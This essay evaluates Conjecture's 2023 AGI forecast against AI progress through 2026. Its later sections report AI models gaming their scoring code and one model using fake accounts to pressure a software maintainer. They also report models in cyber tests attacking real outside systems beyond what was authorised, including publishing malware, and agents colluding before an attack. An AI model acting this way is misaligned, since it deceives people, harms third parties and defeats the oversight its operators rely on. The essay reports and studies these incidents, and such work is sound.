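# Conjecture's "AGI in sight: our look at the game board" (2023) as a forecast

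## What the post claimed and how far it can be scored

Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI company in London, published the short post *AGI in sight* on 18 February 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Miotti and Alfour wrote that AGI had a significant chance of arriving in less than five years, that nobody knew how to make it safe, and that companies were racing to build it with nothing to slow them down. The five years end on 18 February 2028, so as of December 2026 the main forecast is still open, but much of what they said in support of it can already be checked.

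### The authors and their company

Alfour, who had earlier run a firm that built core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency, founded Conjecture with Connor Leahy and Sid Black in late 2021. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) set out plans for a for-profit start-up, backed by venture capital, that would work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The founders wrote "We default to short timelines", where a timeline is an estimate of how long AGI will take. They also said they would keep research private by default because they feared some of it could do harm if it spread. The 2023 post reflects both the short timelines and the preference for privacy.

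According to *Andrea Miotti*, a profile on the careers site The Org, Miotti came from technology-policy consulting in Brussels and joined Conjecture in June 2022 as Head of Strategy and Governance. The think tank ITIF's page, also titled *Andrea Miotti*, gives his title as Head of AI Policy and Governance and lists a September 2022 event on whether the EU should regulate general-purpose AI.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months before the post, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine while Alfour and a co-author were still drafting. But Alfour was already pessimistic before Bing Chat. On 11 December 2022 Alfour debated the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on Slack, in an exchange published as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, and gave three reasons for pessimism: a race to the bottom between AGI developers, the difficulty of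 alignment, and the lack of time. The February post has much the same structure. Alfour had also listed AGI timelines as a possible topic for the debate, but preferred to discuss safety methods and how the labs would behave.

### The case in the authors' order

Miotti and Alfour began with AGI itself. Five years earlier, they wrote, they had seen many obstacles on the path to it. Since then the field had produced:

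- powerful agents, such as DeepMind's Gato
- reliably good multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text
- systems for just about every language task
- human and social manipulation
- robots
- AI that was superhuman at just about any task with a benchmark, meaning a standard test

The robots entry originally rested on Boston Dynamics alone. The authors added three research systems after a reader suggested better examples.

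Conjecture then made its boldest claim, about how long any remaining obstacle could last. The sentence has so many negatives that its literal meaning is the opposite of what readers took from it. They understood it to mean that no obstacle Conjecture could think of would survive six months of serious effort, which is surely what Conjecture intended.

On safety, they concluded that "We have no airbag". They wrote that language models constantly make things up, and that nobody can explain how a large model reaches its decisions. They also wrote that optimisers, programs that search for whatever earns the highest score, find weird solutions such as breaking the simulation they run in, and that few people take this as a warning. They added that the usual training methods had not worked well, and that nobody had predicted what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do before people played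 with it.

Conjecture named Adept (a start-up training a neural network to use every software tool), DeepMind and OpenAI as companies in the race to AGI, and quoted each one's stated mission. It knew of no regulation that slowed AGI development and no major lab that wanted to slow down. It listed eight arguments it had heard against slowing, including that stronger AI would help with safety research and that an authoritarian country might otherwise get there first, but did not answer them one by one. It told readers to ask people at AI companies about their alignment plans and share the answers. The post ended on a slightly less bleak note, saying that full alignment looked far off but that narrower problems, such as keeping AI systems bounded, seemed worth pursuing.

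Eleven of their claims are definite enough to hold up against events:

1. AGI has a "significant probability" of arriving in less than five years, which means before 18 February 2028.
2. No remaining obstacle to AGI will last more than six months once developers put effort into removing it.
3. AI systems already beat humans at just about any task that has a benchmark.
4. Nobody knows how to make large language models truthful at scale.
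5. Nobody understands how large models reach their decisions, and interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings) is in its infancy.
6. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to give answers that human raters prefer, has not worked well, and neither has other fine-tuning.
7. Misalignment, meaning an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, will become more egregious as models grow more powerful.
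8. Nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and developers will know even less about larger ones.
9. A race to build AGI is under way.
10. No regulation has slowed AGI development.
11. No major lab has helped to slow it down or publicly shown interest in doing so.

Claims 1, 2 and 7 and the second half of claim 8 are forecasts. The rest describe February 2023, so we can check whether they were true then and how long they stayed true. Each claim is scored at the end of 2025 and again in December 2026 as held, partly held, failed, not yet due or impossible to score. Claim 1 is not yet due at either date, and it also has a more serious problem.

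### Two undefined terms and a request for silence

Miotti and Alfour never defined AGI. They wrote that general AIs already existed and were merely "not powerful enough yet to count as True AGIs", but didn't say how powerful an AI had to be to count. One reader asked whether they meant broader competence on the existing tests, long-term memory and a continuous train of thought, goal-directed behaviour, or superhuman skill at everything. Another suggested a common definition, a machine that behaves intelligently over many domains, and got the reply that existing systems seemed to qualify already. A third used the term only for a system that could develop far-future technology with almost no further human help.

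Whether the forecast counts as correct depends on which of these definitions is used. It had come true by the loosest definition before Conjecture published it, but by the strictest it would have failed even if AI were doing most office work in 2028.

The phrase "significant probability" is also vague. A reader who defended it took it to mean a chance high enough to deserve attention, and for an event this large 5% might be enough. Yet *AGI in sight* headed the same passage "AGI is happening soon" and summed it up as "AGI by default very soon", which sounds like better than even odds. At least one reader accepted claim 1 while rejecting most of the reasoning around it. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who thought AGI as likely as not to arrive within eight or nine years agreed that it might come within five, but called the post's statements about obstacles "absurdly far off the mark".

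Two other readers gave dates without a qualifier such as "significant". One wrote that AGI would appear no later than 2025, and the other publicly predicted no AGI for twenty years. They didn't define AGI either.

Claim 2 is hard to score for a different reason. Miotti and Alfour invited readers who saw major obstacles to say so in the comments, but added, "please do not state what those obstacles are." So nobody drew up a list in February 2023 that one could check later. Many readers complied. One, who had worked in AI on and off since 1979, said they saw a single obstacle and named it only after someone else had published a long post on the subject. Another named no obstacles but offered to bet that ten authors from the big machine-learning conferences would together supply more than ten well-defined ones.

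Several people objected that the request damaged open argument. One of them pointed out that Miotti and Alfour had told readers to question everyone and trust nobody blindly, then asked for silence on the point in dispute. The two had also written that things were worse than they could describe, without elaborating. A harsher comment on the Effective Altruism Forum said that the post urged people to panic and gossip, relied on private conversations that outsiders could not verify, and gave no model of how AI progress would lead to AGI by any particular date. The commenter thought there were good arguments for a median of five to ten years, but that Miotti and Alfour had not made them.

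Defenders of silence argued that a reader who names an obstacle gains nothing if they are wrong about it, and helps the people building AGI if they are right. One reply was that developers would run into the obstacle anyway. Defenders answered that people often fail to recognise what they keep running into, and that a well-stated problem is much easier to solve. They also argued that pooling lists of obstacles would make this worse, since each developer could then work on several at once instead of discovering them one after another.

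That is a fair argument for withholding a new technical idea. It is much weaker for obstacles that specialists had already discussed in print, and a reader soon linked to a journal article on expert disagreement about the limits of deep learning. It also doesn't justify leaving out a number. One commenter suggested that people keep their obstacles private and state only how much time they expected the obstacles to add, and guessed about three years. Miotti and Alfour could similarly have given a definition and a percentage without telling AI developers anything useful.

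"AGI in sight" does not claim to be a full argument. It acknowledges that it does not go deeply into the models behind it, warns readers to treat it as biased because its writers worked at Conjecture, and offers to address the main disagreements later if people are interested.

### What "significant" may have meant at Conjecture

The closest thing to a numerical forecast is a separate survey of Conjecture's staff, which Maris Sala ran in April 2023. Conjecture (2023) published the results that May. Of 23 respondents, 18 gave usable answers on when AGI would arrive. Sala used a definition of AGI from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, so the respondents were all predicting the same event.

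Their medians ranged from 2027 to 2035, with most at either 2030 or 2035. The Metaculus community's forecast at the time was 2031. Sala also collected each person's lower quartile, the year by which that person gave AGI a 25% chance. The latest was 2030, so all 18 thought there was at least a 25% chance of AGI by then. Their upper quartiles varied far more, from 2029 to 2300.

The five-year window closes early in 2028. A median of 2027 implies a chance of about 50% or higher that AGI arrives within that window, and a lower quartile of 2030 implies a chance below 25%. It is therefore a reasonable guess that "significant" meant roughly 15% to 50% inside the company, with most people well below 50%, which is a much weaker claim than "by default very soon".

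Any forecast inferred for the post from the staff survey is only a guess. The figures describe the staff as a group, so they don't show how either author answered, and the survey came two months after the post, with OpenAI releasing GPT-4 in between. Sala thought the staff had probably anchored on the Metaculus figure, and suspected that they had taken more care over their medians than their quartiles. That matters because a five-year forecast depends on the early tail of the curve. A reader of the survey also pointed out that a company founded on short timelines will attract people who share them, so the numbers are better evidence of what Conjecture believed than of when AGI will come.

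### What one outcome can show

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If "significant" meant 30%, the forecast would score (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if AGI fails to arrive and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does arrive. A more sceptical 10% forecast would score 0.01 and 0.81 respectively.

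| Stated probability | Score if AGI does not arrive in the window | Score if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If February 2028 passes without AGI, the sceptic will score better by only 0.08, whereas the 30% forecaster will score better by 0.32 if AGI arrives by then. In either case, someone who had correctly forecast the outcome with a flat 0% or 100% would beat them both with a perfect score. Scoring a single event therefore favours whoever was most extreme in the right direction, however poor their reasoning.

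Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking it equally likely that the 10% or the 30% forecaster has the right probability. The 10% forecaster gave non-arrival a 90% chance and the 30% forecaster gave it 70%, so if AGI does not arrive, the onlooker's confidence in the 10% forecaster should rise from 50% to about 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6). If AGI does arrive, confidence in the 30% forecaster should rise from 50% to 75% (0.3 ÷ 0.4).

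If AGI has not arrived by February 2028, that would count slightly against Miotti and Alfour, and its arrival before then would count somewhat more in their favor. Neither outcome would show that 30% was the right number. Testing that would require many forecasts, to see whether events a forecaster rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the headline claim is only one forecast. Claims 2 to 11 give us more to assess, because they concern Miotti and Alfour's reasons for expecting AGI soon and for fearing it.

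### What the authors have said since

Soon after the post appeared, a reader asked whether Conjecture had anyone working on forecasts, or would just keep its timelines until New Year's Day 2028 and then, if everyone was still alive, write a new strategy. Neither author has fully answered that question in public since.

In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues published *The Compendium*, a long document meant to collect the arguments behind their view of the AGI race. They called it a living document, which they would update as they changed their minds. That is sensible for an explainer, but it makes a forecast harder to pin down. An early reader complained that it gave no detailed argument for why godlike AI would lead to human extinction. The authors replied that others had told them the same and that they were working on it. Critics had made a similar complaint in 2023 about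 the post's reasoning on timelines.

Miotti now runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Answering critics on LessWrong in 2026, Miotti listed about a dozen public statements that Leahy, Alfour and Miotti had made since 2023. They include Alfour and Leahy's testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee in December 2025, Miotti's testimony to the same committee in March 2026, and a *Spectator* article of May 2026 headed "We are closer to AI extinction than we think". Miotti offered them all as warnings about extinction, not as forecasts of when AGI would arrive. Miotti (2026) was no less urgent in September 2026, calling on governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act at once "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

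The term AGI has also become less prominent. A ban on superintelligence concerns a more powerful system than the AGI Miotti and Alfour forecast, so even a dated prediction of superintelligence would not settle claim 1. Miotti has linked to a retrospective on the company, *Conjecture: a retrospective*, but neither he nor Alfour appears to have published one on the forecast.

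## Was AGI close, with no lasting obstacle?

As of December 2026, AI cannot do the full range of human intellectual work, so AGI in the usual sense has not arrived. The five-year window has a little over fourteen months left. Miotti and Alfour supported their forecast with two stronger claims, both of which were wrong. They said that any remaining obstacle would fall within about six months of serious effort, and that AI already beat humans at almost any task with a benchmark. But AI has passed some milestones that readers in 2023 thought were far off, and it is improving faster than it was then.

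### The six-month claim

Readers took the post's tangled sentence about obstacles to mean that people would overcome each one within six months of putting effort into it. That is the reading to score, because the next few sentences only make sense that way. In them, Miotti and Alfour challenged readers to think of a problem that AGI companies could not solve with their resources.

Even on that reading, the claim is hard to refute, because it concerns only how long an obstacle lasts once people start working on it. If an obstacle lasts three years, a defender can answer that nobody tried seriously to overcome it until the last few months. The claim also covers only the obstacles Miotti and Alfour had in mind, which they never listed. A fair test needs an obstacle that somebody was already working hard on in February 2023.

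The commenter who put the median for AGI at eight to nine years offered three finished projects as evidence. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach professional standard. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took at least three years, although the commenter thought it was a fairly simple learning problem. OpenAI Five took at least two and a half years to play a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. Large, well-funded teams focused on each project throughout.

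The commenter conceded that labs had since gained computing power and could run experiments faster, and that none of these projects had a whole company's attention. But the three problems were narrow and suited the methods of the day unusually well. If Go took eighteen months, six months looks optimistic for something as vague as long-term memory. The comparison is weaker, though, because the commenter timed whole projects, and a team may solve its main technical problem early and spend the rest of the time on polish.

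Agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, is a better test. The reader who had worked in AI since 1979 eventually named it as the obstacle. Miotti and Alfour had said the field already had "powerful agents", and they pointed to Adept's work on a network that could use every software tool, so serious effort was clearly under way.

The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounted that the programmer Andrej Karpathy still called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, 32 months after the post. Two months later Karpathy had reversed that view, as had tens of thousands of programmers who tried Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Agency had remained an obstacle for several times longer than six months, despite efforts to overcome it. Because Claim 2 covered every obstacle, this one exception was enough to make it false by the end of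 2025.

The way agents improved is more to Conjecture's credit. Many people in 2025 thought agents would first need some new ability, such as continual learning, which means picking up skills on the job. Wiblin found no progress on continual learning, and attributed the improvement in agents to more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Models got each step right often enough to complete long chains of steps. So labs don't have to remove every obstacle their critics name, because some stop mattering as models improve.

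### What happened to the obstacles readers named

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, according to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5.2 reached 6 hours 34 minutes that December, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached almost 12 hours in February 2026.

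Reliability, which several readers in 2023 thought was the real problem, has improved less. When METR requires 80% success instead of 50%, GPT-5.2's horizon shrinks to 55 minutes and Opus 4.6's to 1 hour 10 minutes. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose by 82% but the 80% horizon rose by only 27%. The models come from different companies, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but both have a large gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. Wiblin also reports METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest, however many attempts it gets.

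One commenter in 2023 said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, would be an alarming breakthrough, but thought it unlikely at that point. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a long-standing result on a related problem. By October an AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the argument.

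On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the full proof. In a statement quoted in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge described discovering it "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

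Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No human-readable version of the proof exists. Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026).

The proof came 45 months after Conjecture's post but only about three months after Anthropic reported Claude's failure. If the count starts with Claude's attempt, the problem was probably solved within six months of serious effort, as Miotti and Alfour would have predicted, but if it starts in 1859, the solution took 167 years. AI companies had also been working on research mathematics before August, since an OpenAI model had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture in May. The proof is a striking success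 for AI, but it doesn't settle the six-month claim.

One reader also asked how close AI was to loading a dishwasher or making an omelette, and others agreed that robotics lagged. Some reasonably replied that people usually automate a chore by redesigning it, as they did with dishwashing, and that robots are too scarce and expensive to produce much training data. Another reader suggested that self-driving might be almost as hard as AGI, and doubted that anyone in the industry expected wide deployment in bad weather or difficult terrain within five years, the same deadline as in Conjecture's forecast.

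| Obstacle or test | End of 2025 (34 months after the post) | December 2026 (45 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an agent over long tasks | Agents had just become useful for programming, after about 34 months | Agents often finish software tasks that take people a day or more, but run businesses badly |
| Reliability | 80% horizon of 55 minutes | Better, but still unsolved after 45 months |
| Household robotics | Demonstrations, with no general household robot in wide use | Unsolved after 45 months |
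| Self-driving in bad weather | Driverless taxis in several American cities, mostly warm ones | Open after 45 months, with the reader's deadline in February 2028 |
| AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No proof | Proved after 45 months |

### The benchmark claim

Miotti and Alfour were wrong to say in February 2023 that AI was superhuman at just about any task with a benchmark. One reader called this "just a false claim", even for purely digital work. Another pointed out that researchers choose problems on which they think AI has a chance, so a long list of successes is weak evidence about the many measurable jobs that people are still paid to do. METR's time horizons are also evidence against the claim, because METR would have had little left to track over the next three years if AI had already beaten people at nearly everything measurable.

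The claim has since become much closer to true. OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. Wiblin reports that by July 2026, AI graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Human graders might well have favored the model less often. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the improvement is real.

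Models still fall short on longer and messier benchmarks. Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. Models typically finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later, but the designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000. AA-Briefcase sets a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, and Fable 5 met every requirement in only about 3% of the tasks. Claim 3 was false at both scoring dates, though by 2026 it was nearly true for short office tasks with clear instructions.

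### How fast AI is improving

METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled about every four months since. By July 2026 the best models were finishing tasks of 12 to 24 hours and had reached the top of METR's scale. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at judgment than at coding.

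The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's human testers are also new to each task. Someone who already knew the software might need only a tenth of the time, so a 12-hour task could take an experienced employee little more than an hour.

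Equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Anyone who extends the trend line to AGI has to assume that difficulty won't rise sharply at longer task lengths.

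The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines about 40 benchmarks into one score, though no score corresponds to AGI. Wiblin describes steady progress from 2022 to 2024, then growth two to three times as fast from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration, but even in the most pessimistic, AI was advancing as fast in late 2025 as it ever had.

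### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI takes over more of AI research, the remaining obstacles should be overcome faster. That makes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the most important evidence for Conjecture's view. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

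It is uncertain how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, put the pace since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

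A small experiment gives similar evidence. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on one easily scored task.

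Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Wiblin, however, argued in July that a company that automated all its staff would still need chips to run experiments, and might at most double its pace. Most of the evidence for acceleration also comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

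### Messy work

Research and management involve a lot of work with no clear answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

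Andon Labs has put AI in charge of real businesses. At its café in Stockholm, an AI manager called Mona hired two baristas and found electricity and broadband suppliers. It also invented a floor plan for an outdoor-seating application, impersonated an employee to seek an alcohol licence, and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, as Wiblin points out, and models from earlier years would have lost track of the job altogether.

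Nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is closing. Companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and it is unclear how much of the resulting skill carries over to work without such answers. Today's methods might be enough for AGI if a lot of it does. But if little does, AI could become superb at programming and stay mediocre at running a research programme, which would be the kind of lasting obstacle Miotti and Alfour couldn't think of.

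### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts made early in 2026 did not put AGI any sooner than those of 2023. In Conjecture's 2023 staff survey, most medians were 2030 or 2035. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that Metaculus forecasters moved their date from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. The sample leans towards people who already worry about AI, and one critic objected that the organisers had drawn it from a single intellectual circle.

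Many forecasters then moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Kokotajlo now thought an 80% horizon of one year, rather than three, would be enough.

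A working year is about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes would take nearly eleven doublings, or until autumn 2029 at four months each. The trend would therefore have to speed up to meet Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date. At the steady rate, the 80% horizon in February 2028 would be about 75 hours, or nearly two weeks of well-specified software work. That would be remarkable, but well short of the full range of intellectual work.

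Wiblin shortened his own AGI timeline by about a year over the first half of 2026. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027, but thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July he could imagine it in 2027 and thought it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s, and noted that some people in the industry think superintelligence is 15 to 25 years away.

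The verdict on claim 1 depends on which kind of AI one has in mind:

| Meaning of AGI | Verdict in December 2026 | Prospects by February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves intelligently over many domains | Held before the post appeared | Already met |
| Does roughly the full range of human intellectual work | Not yet due | Possible, but ahead of most forecasts |
| Could do more than 90% of 2025 jobs better and more cheaply | Not yet due | Less likely, because it includes physical work |
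| Develops far-future technology with almost no human help | Not yet due | Least likely |

Miotti and Alfour had themselves ruled out the loosest meaning. If claim 1 is read as covering the full range of intellectual work, its deadline had not arrived at either scoring date, and it looks more plausible in December 2026 than it did a year earlier. Many of the people surveyed in February might accept the claim if "significant probability" meant 10%. But if it meant "AGI by default very soon", most of them and the AI Futures Project would have said February 2028 was too early.

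## Did safety methods fall behind?

Language models have become more helpful and less prone to error since February 2023, as one of Miotti and Alfour's sharpest critics predicted. But the models' worst behavior has become more serious, as Miotti and Alfour predicted, and both forecasts have proved more accurate than the reasoning behind them.

### The dispute over RLHF

Miotti and Alfour wrote that RLHF and other fine-tuning had "not worked well so far", and linked to three pieces of research. A LessWrong commenter went through them. The first claimed that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied. The second showed that Anthropic's RLHF-trained models have different personalities from their base models. The third mostly referred back to the first two, then discussed theoretical limits. The commenter called them bad citations for the claim, since nobody had explained why less variety or a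 changed personality was a failure.

The commenter also thought Miotti and Alfour had picked the wrong symptoms when they complained that models were unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. To earn high ratings, a model has to work out what people will like, and a weak model does this badly. The commenter therefore attributed the faults to limited ability and expected them to fade as models got smarter.

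The commenter still thought RLHF was "obviously inadequate" for very powerful models. Human raters will eventually be unable to understand the consequences of a model's proposals. RLHF also can't constrain a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well in training only because doing so serves other aims.

The two sides agreed about very powerful models but disagreed about the next few years. Miotti and Alfour expected more egregious misalignment as models grew stronger, because more optimisation would push them into more extreme edge cases. If they were right, failures should have become worse from 2023 to 2026 despite fine-tuning. If the commenter was right, unhelpful and false answers should have become rarer over the same years, and serious misalignment should mainly be a problem for models whose work people can no longer judge. Both could happen, since a model can give fewer bad answers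 overall while its worst failures become more severe.

Alfour's December 2022 debate with Paul Christiano, *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, gives some of the reasoning behind each view. Christiano had earlier run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). Alfour argued that researchers would get poor feedback on whether their methods worked, because concepts like alignment are too big and abstract to measure, and because a method that works in the laboratory may break when a model starts interacting with the outside world. For instance, a model that keeps notes on the internet might store knowledge where tools for examining its internals would miss it. Alfour expected labs to connect their models anyway.

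Christiano thought researchers could get good feedback because they can provoke reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, and measure whether they have reduced it. He gave better than even odds that they could study deceptive alignment the same way if it became a problem. To help people judge plans they couldn't follow, he suggested training a supervisor AI on the same data as the AI that makes the plans. But he admitted that training with human raters might only postpone failures until models surpassed human level.

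They also disagreed about warnings. Alfour thought that bad behaviour in a laboratory wouldn't persuade anyone, and that an AI wouldn't misbehave in the real world until it had enough power to succeed. Christiano expected alarming evidence to appear before then and convince the big labs. He guessed it would delay them by three to six months if the risks looked subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad case.

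### Truthfulness

OpenAI's tests in 2025 show that greater ability doesn't reliably stop a model from making things up. OpenAI asked its models questions about people and published the results that April in the system card, or safety document, released with o3 and o4-mini. The older o1 made things up 16% of the time, compared with 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. But o3 also got more answers right than o1, because it made more claims overall.

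That September, in *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI blamed tests that count only correct answers, because they reward a model for guessing. It compared two small models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made fewer errors than the older one, as the commenter had predicted. It had no more knowledge, but it made fewer errors because it declined to answer much more often when it lacked the answer.

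By 2026, the more worrying falsehoods were about models' own actions. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos 5 had shown "a severe form of dishonesty" when it used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Claim 4, that nobody knows how to make language models truthful at scale, therefore partly held at both scoring dates. Developers can now get a model to guess much less often, but they can't guarantee that it will be honest.

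### Models that break out of their tests

Miotti and Alfour also wrote that optimisers often break their set-ups in unexpected ways, and that very few people find this worrying. The first claim was already well documented in 2023 and has held since. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could see the scoring code, but in under 1% of runs on a larger and more varied set of tasks.

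A year later, Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then reached a security company's database.

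Anthropic at first treated the incidents as operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics faulted the company for blaming the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers reran three of the incidents from various points, sometimes changing the evidence the model saw.

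| Model | How it saw its target | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described it as simulated | It kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Took the internet for a full replica | It had stopped on realising its mistake, but kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed the exercise covered it | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised it |

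OpenAI had similar trouble. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated before a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, so it is no longer true that very few people find such behaviour worrying.

### The UK study of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise in which it deliberately gave several models internet access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's finding that a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

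Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while the other models did so in one of 79. The rate in ordinary use should be far lower, because the testers had turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards and asked it to carry out an attack. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, but in August it had called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

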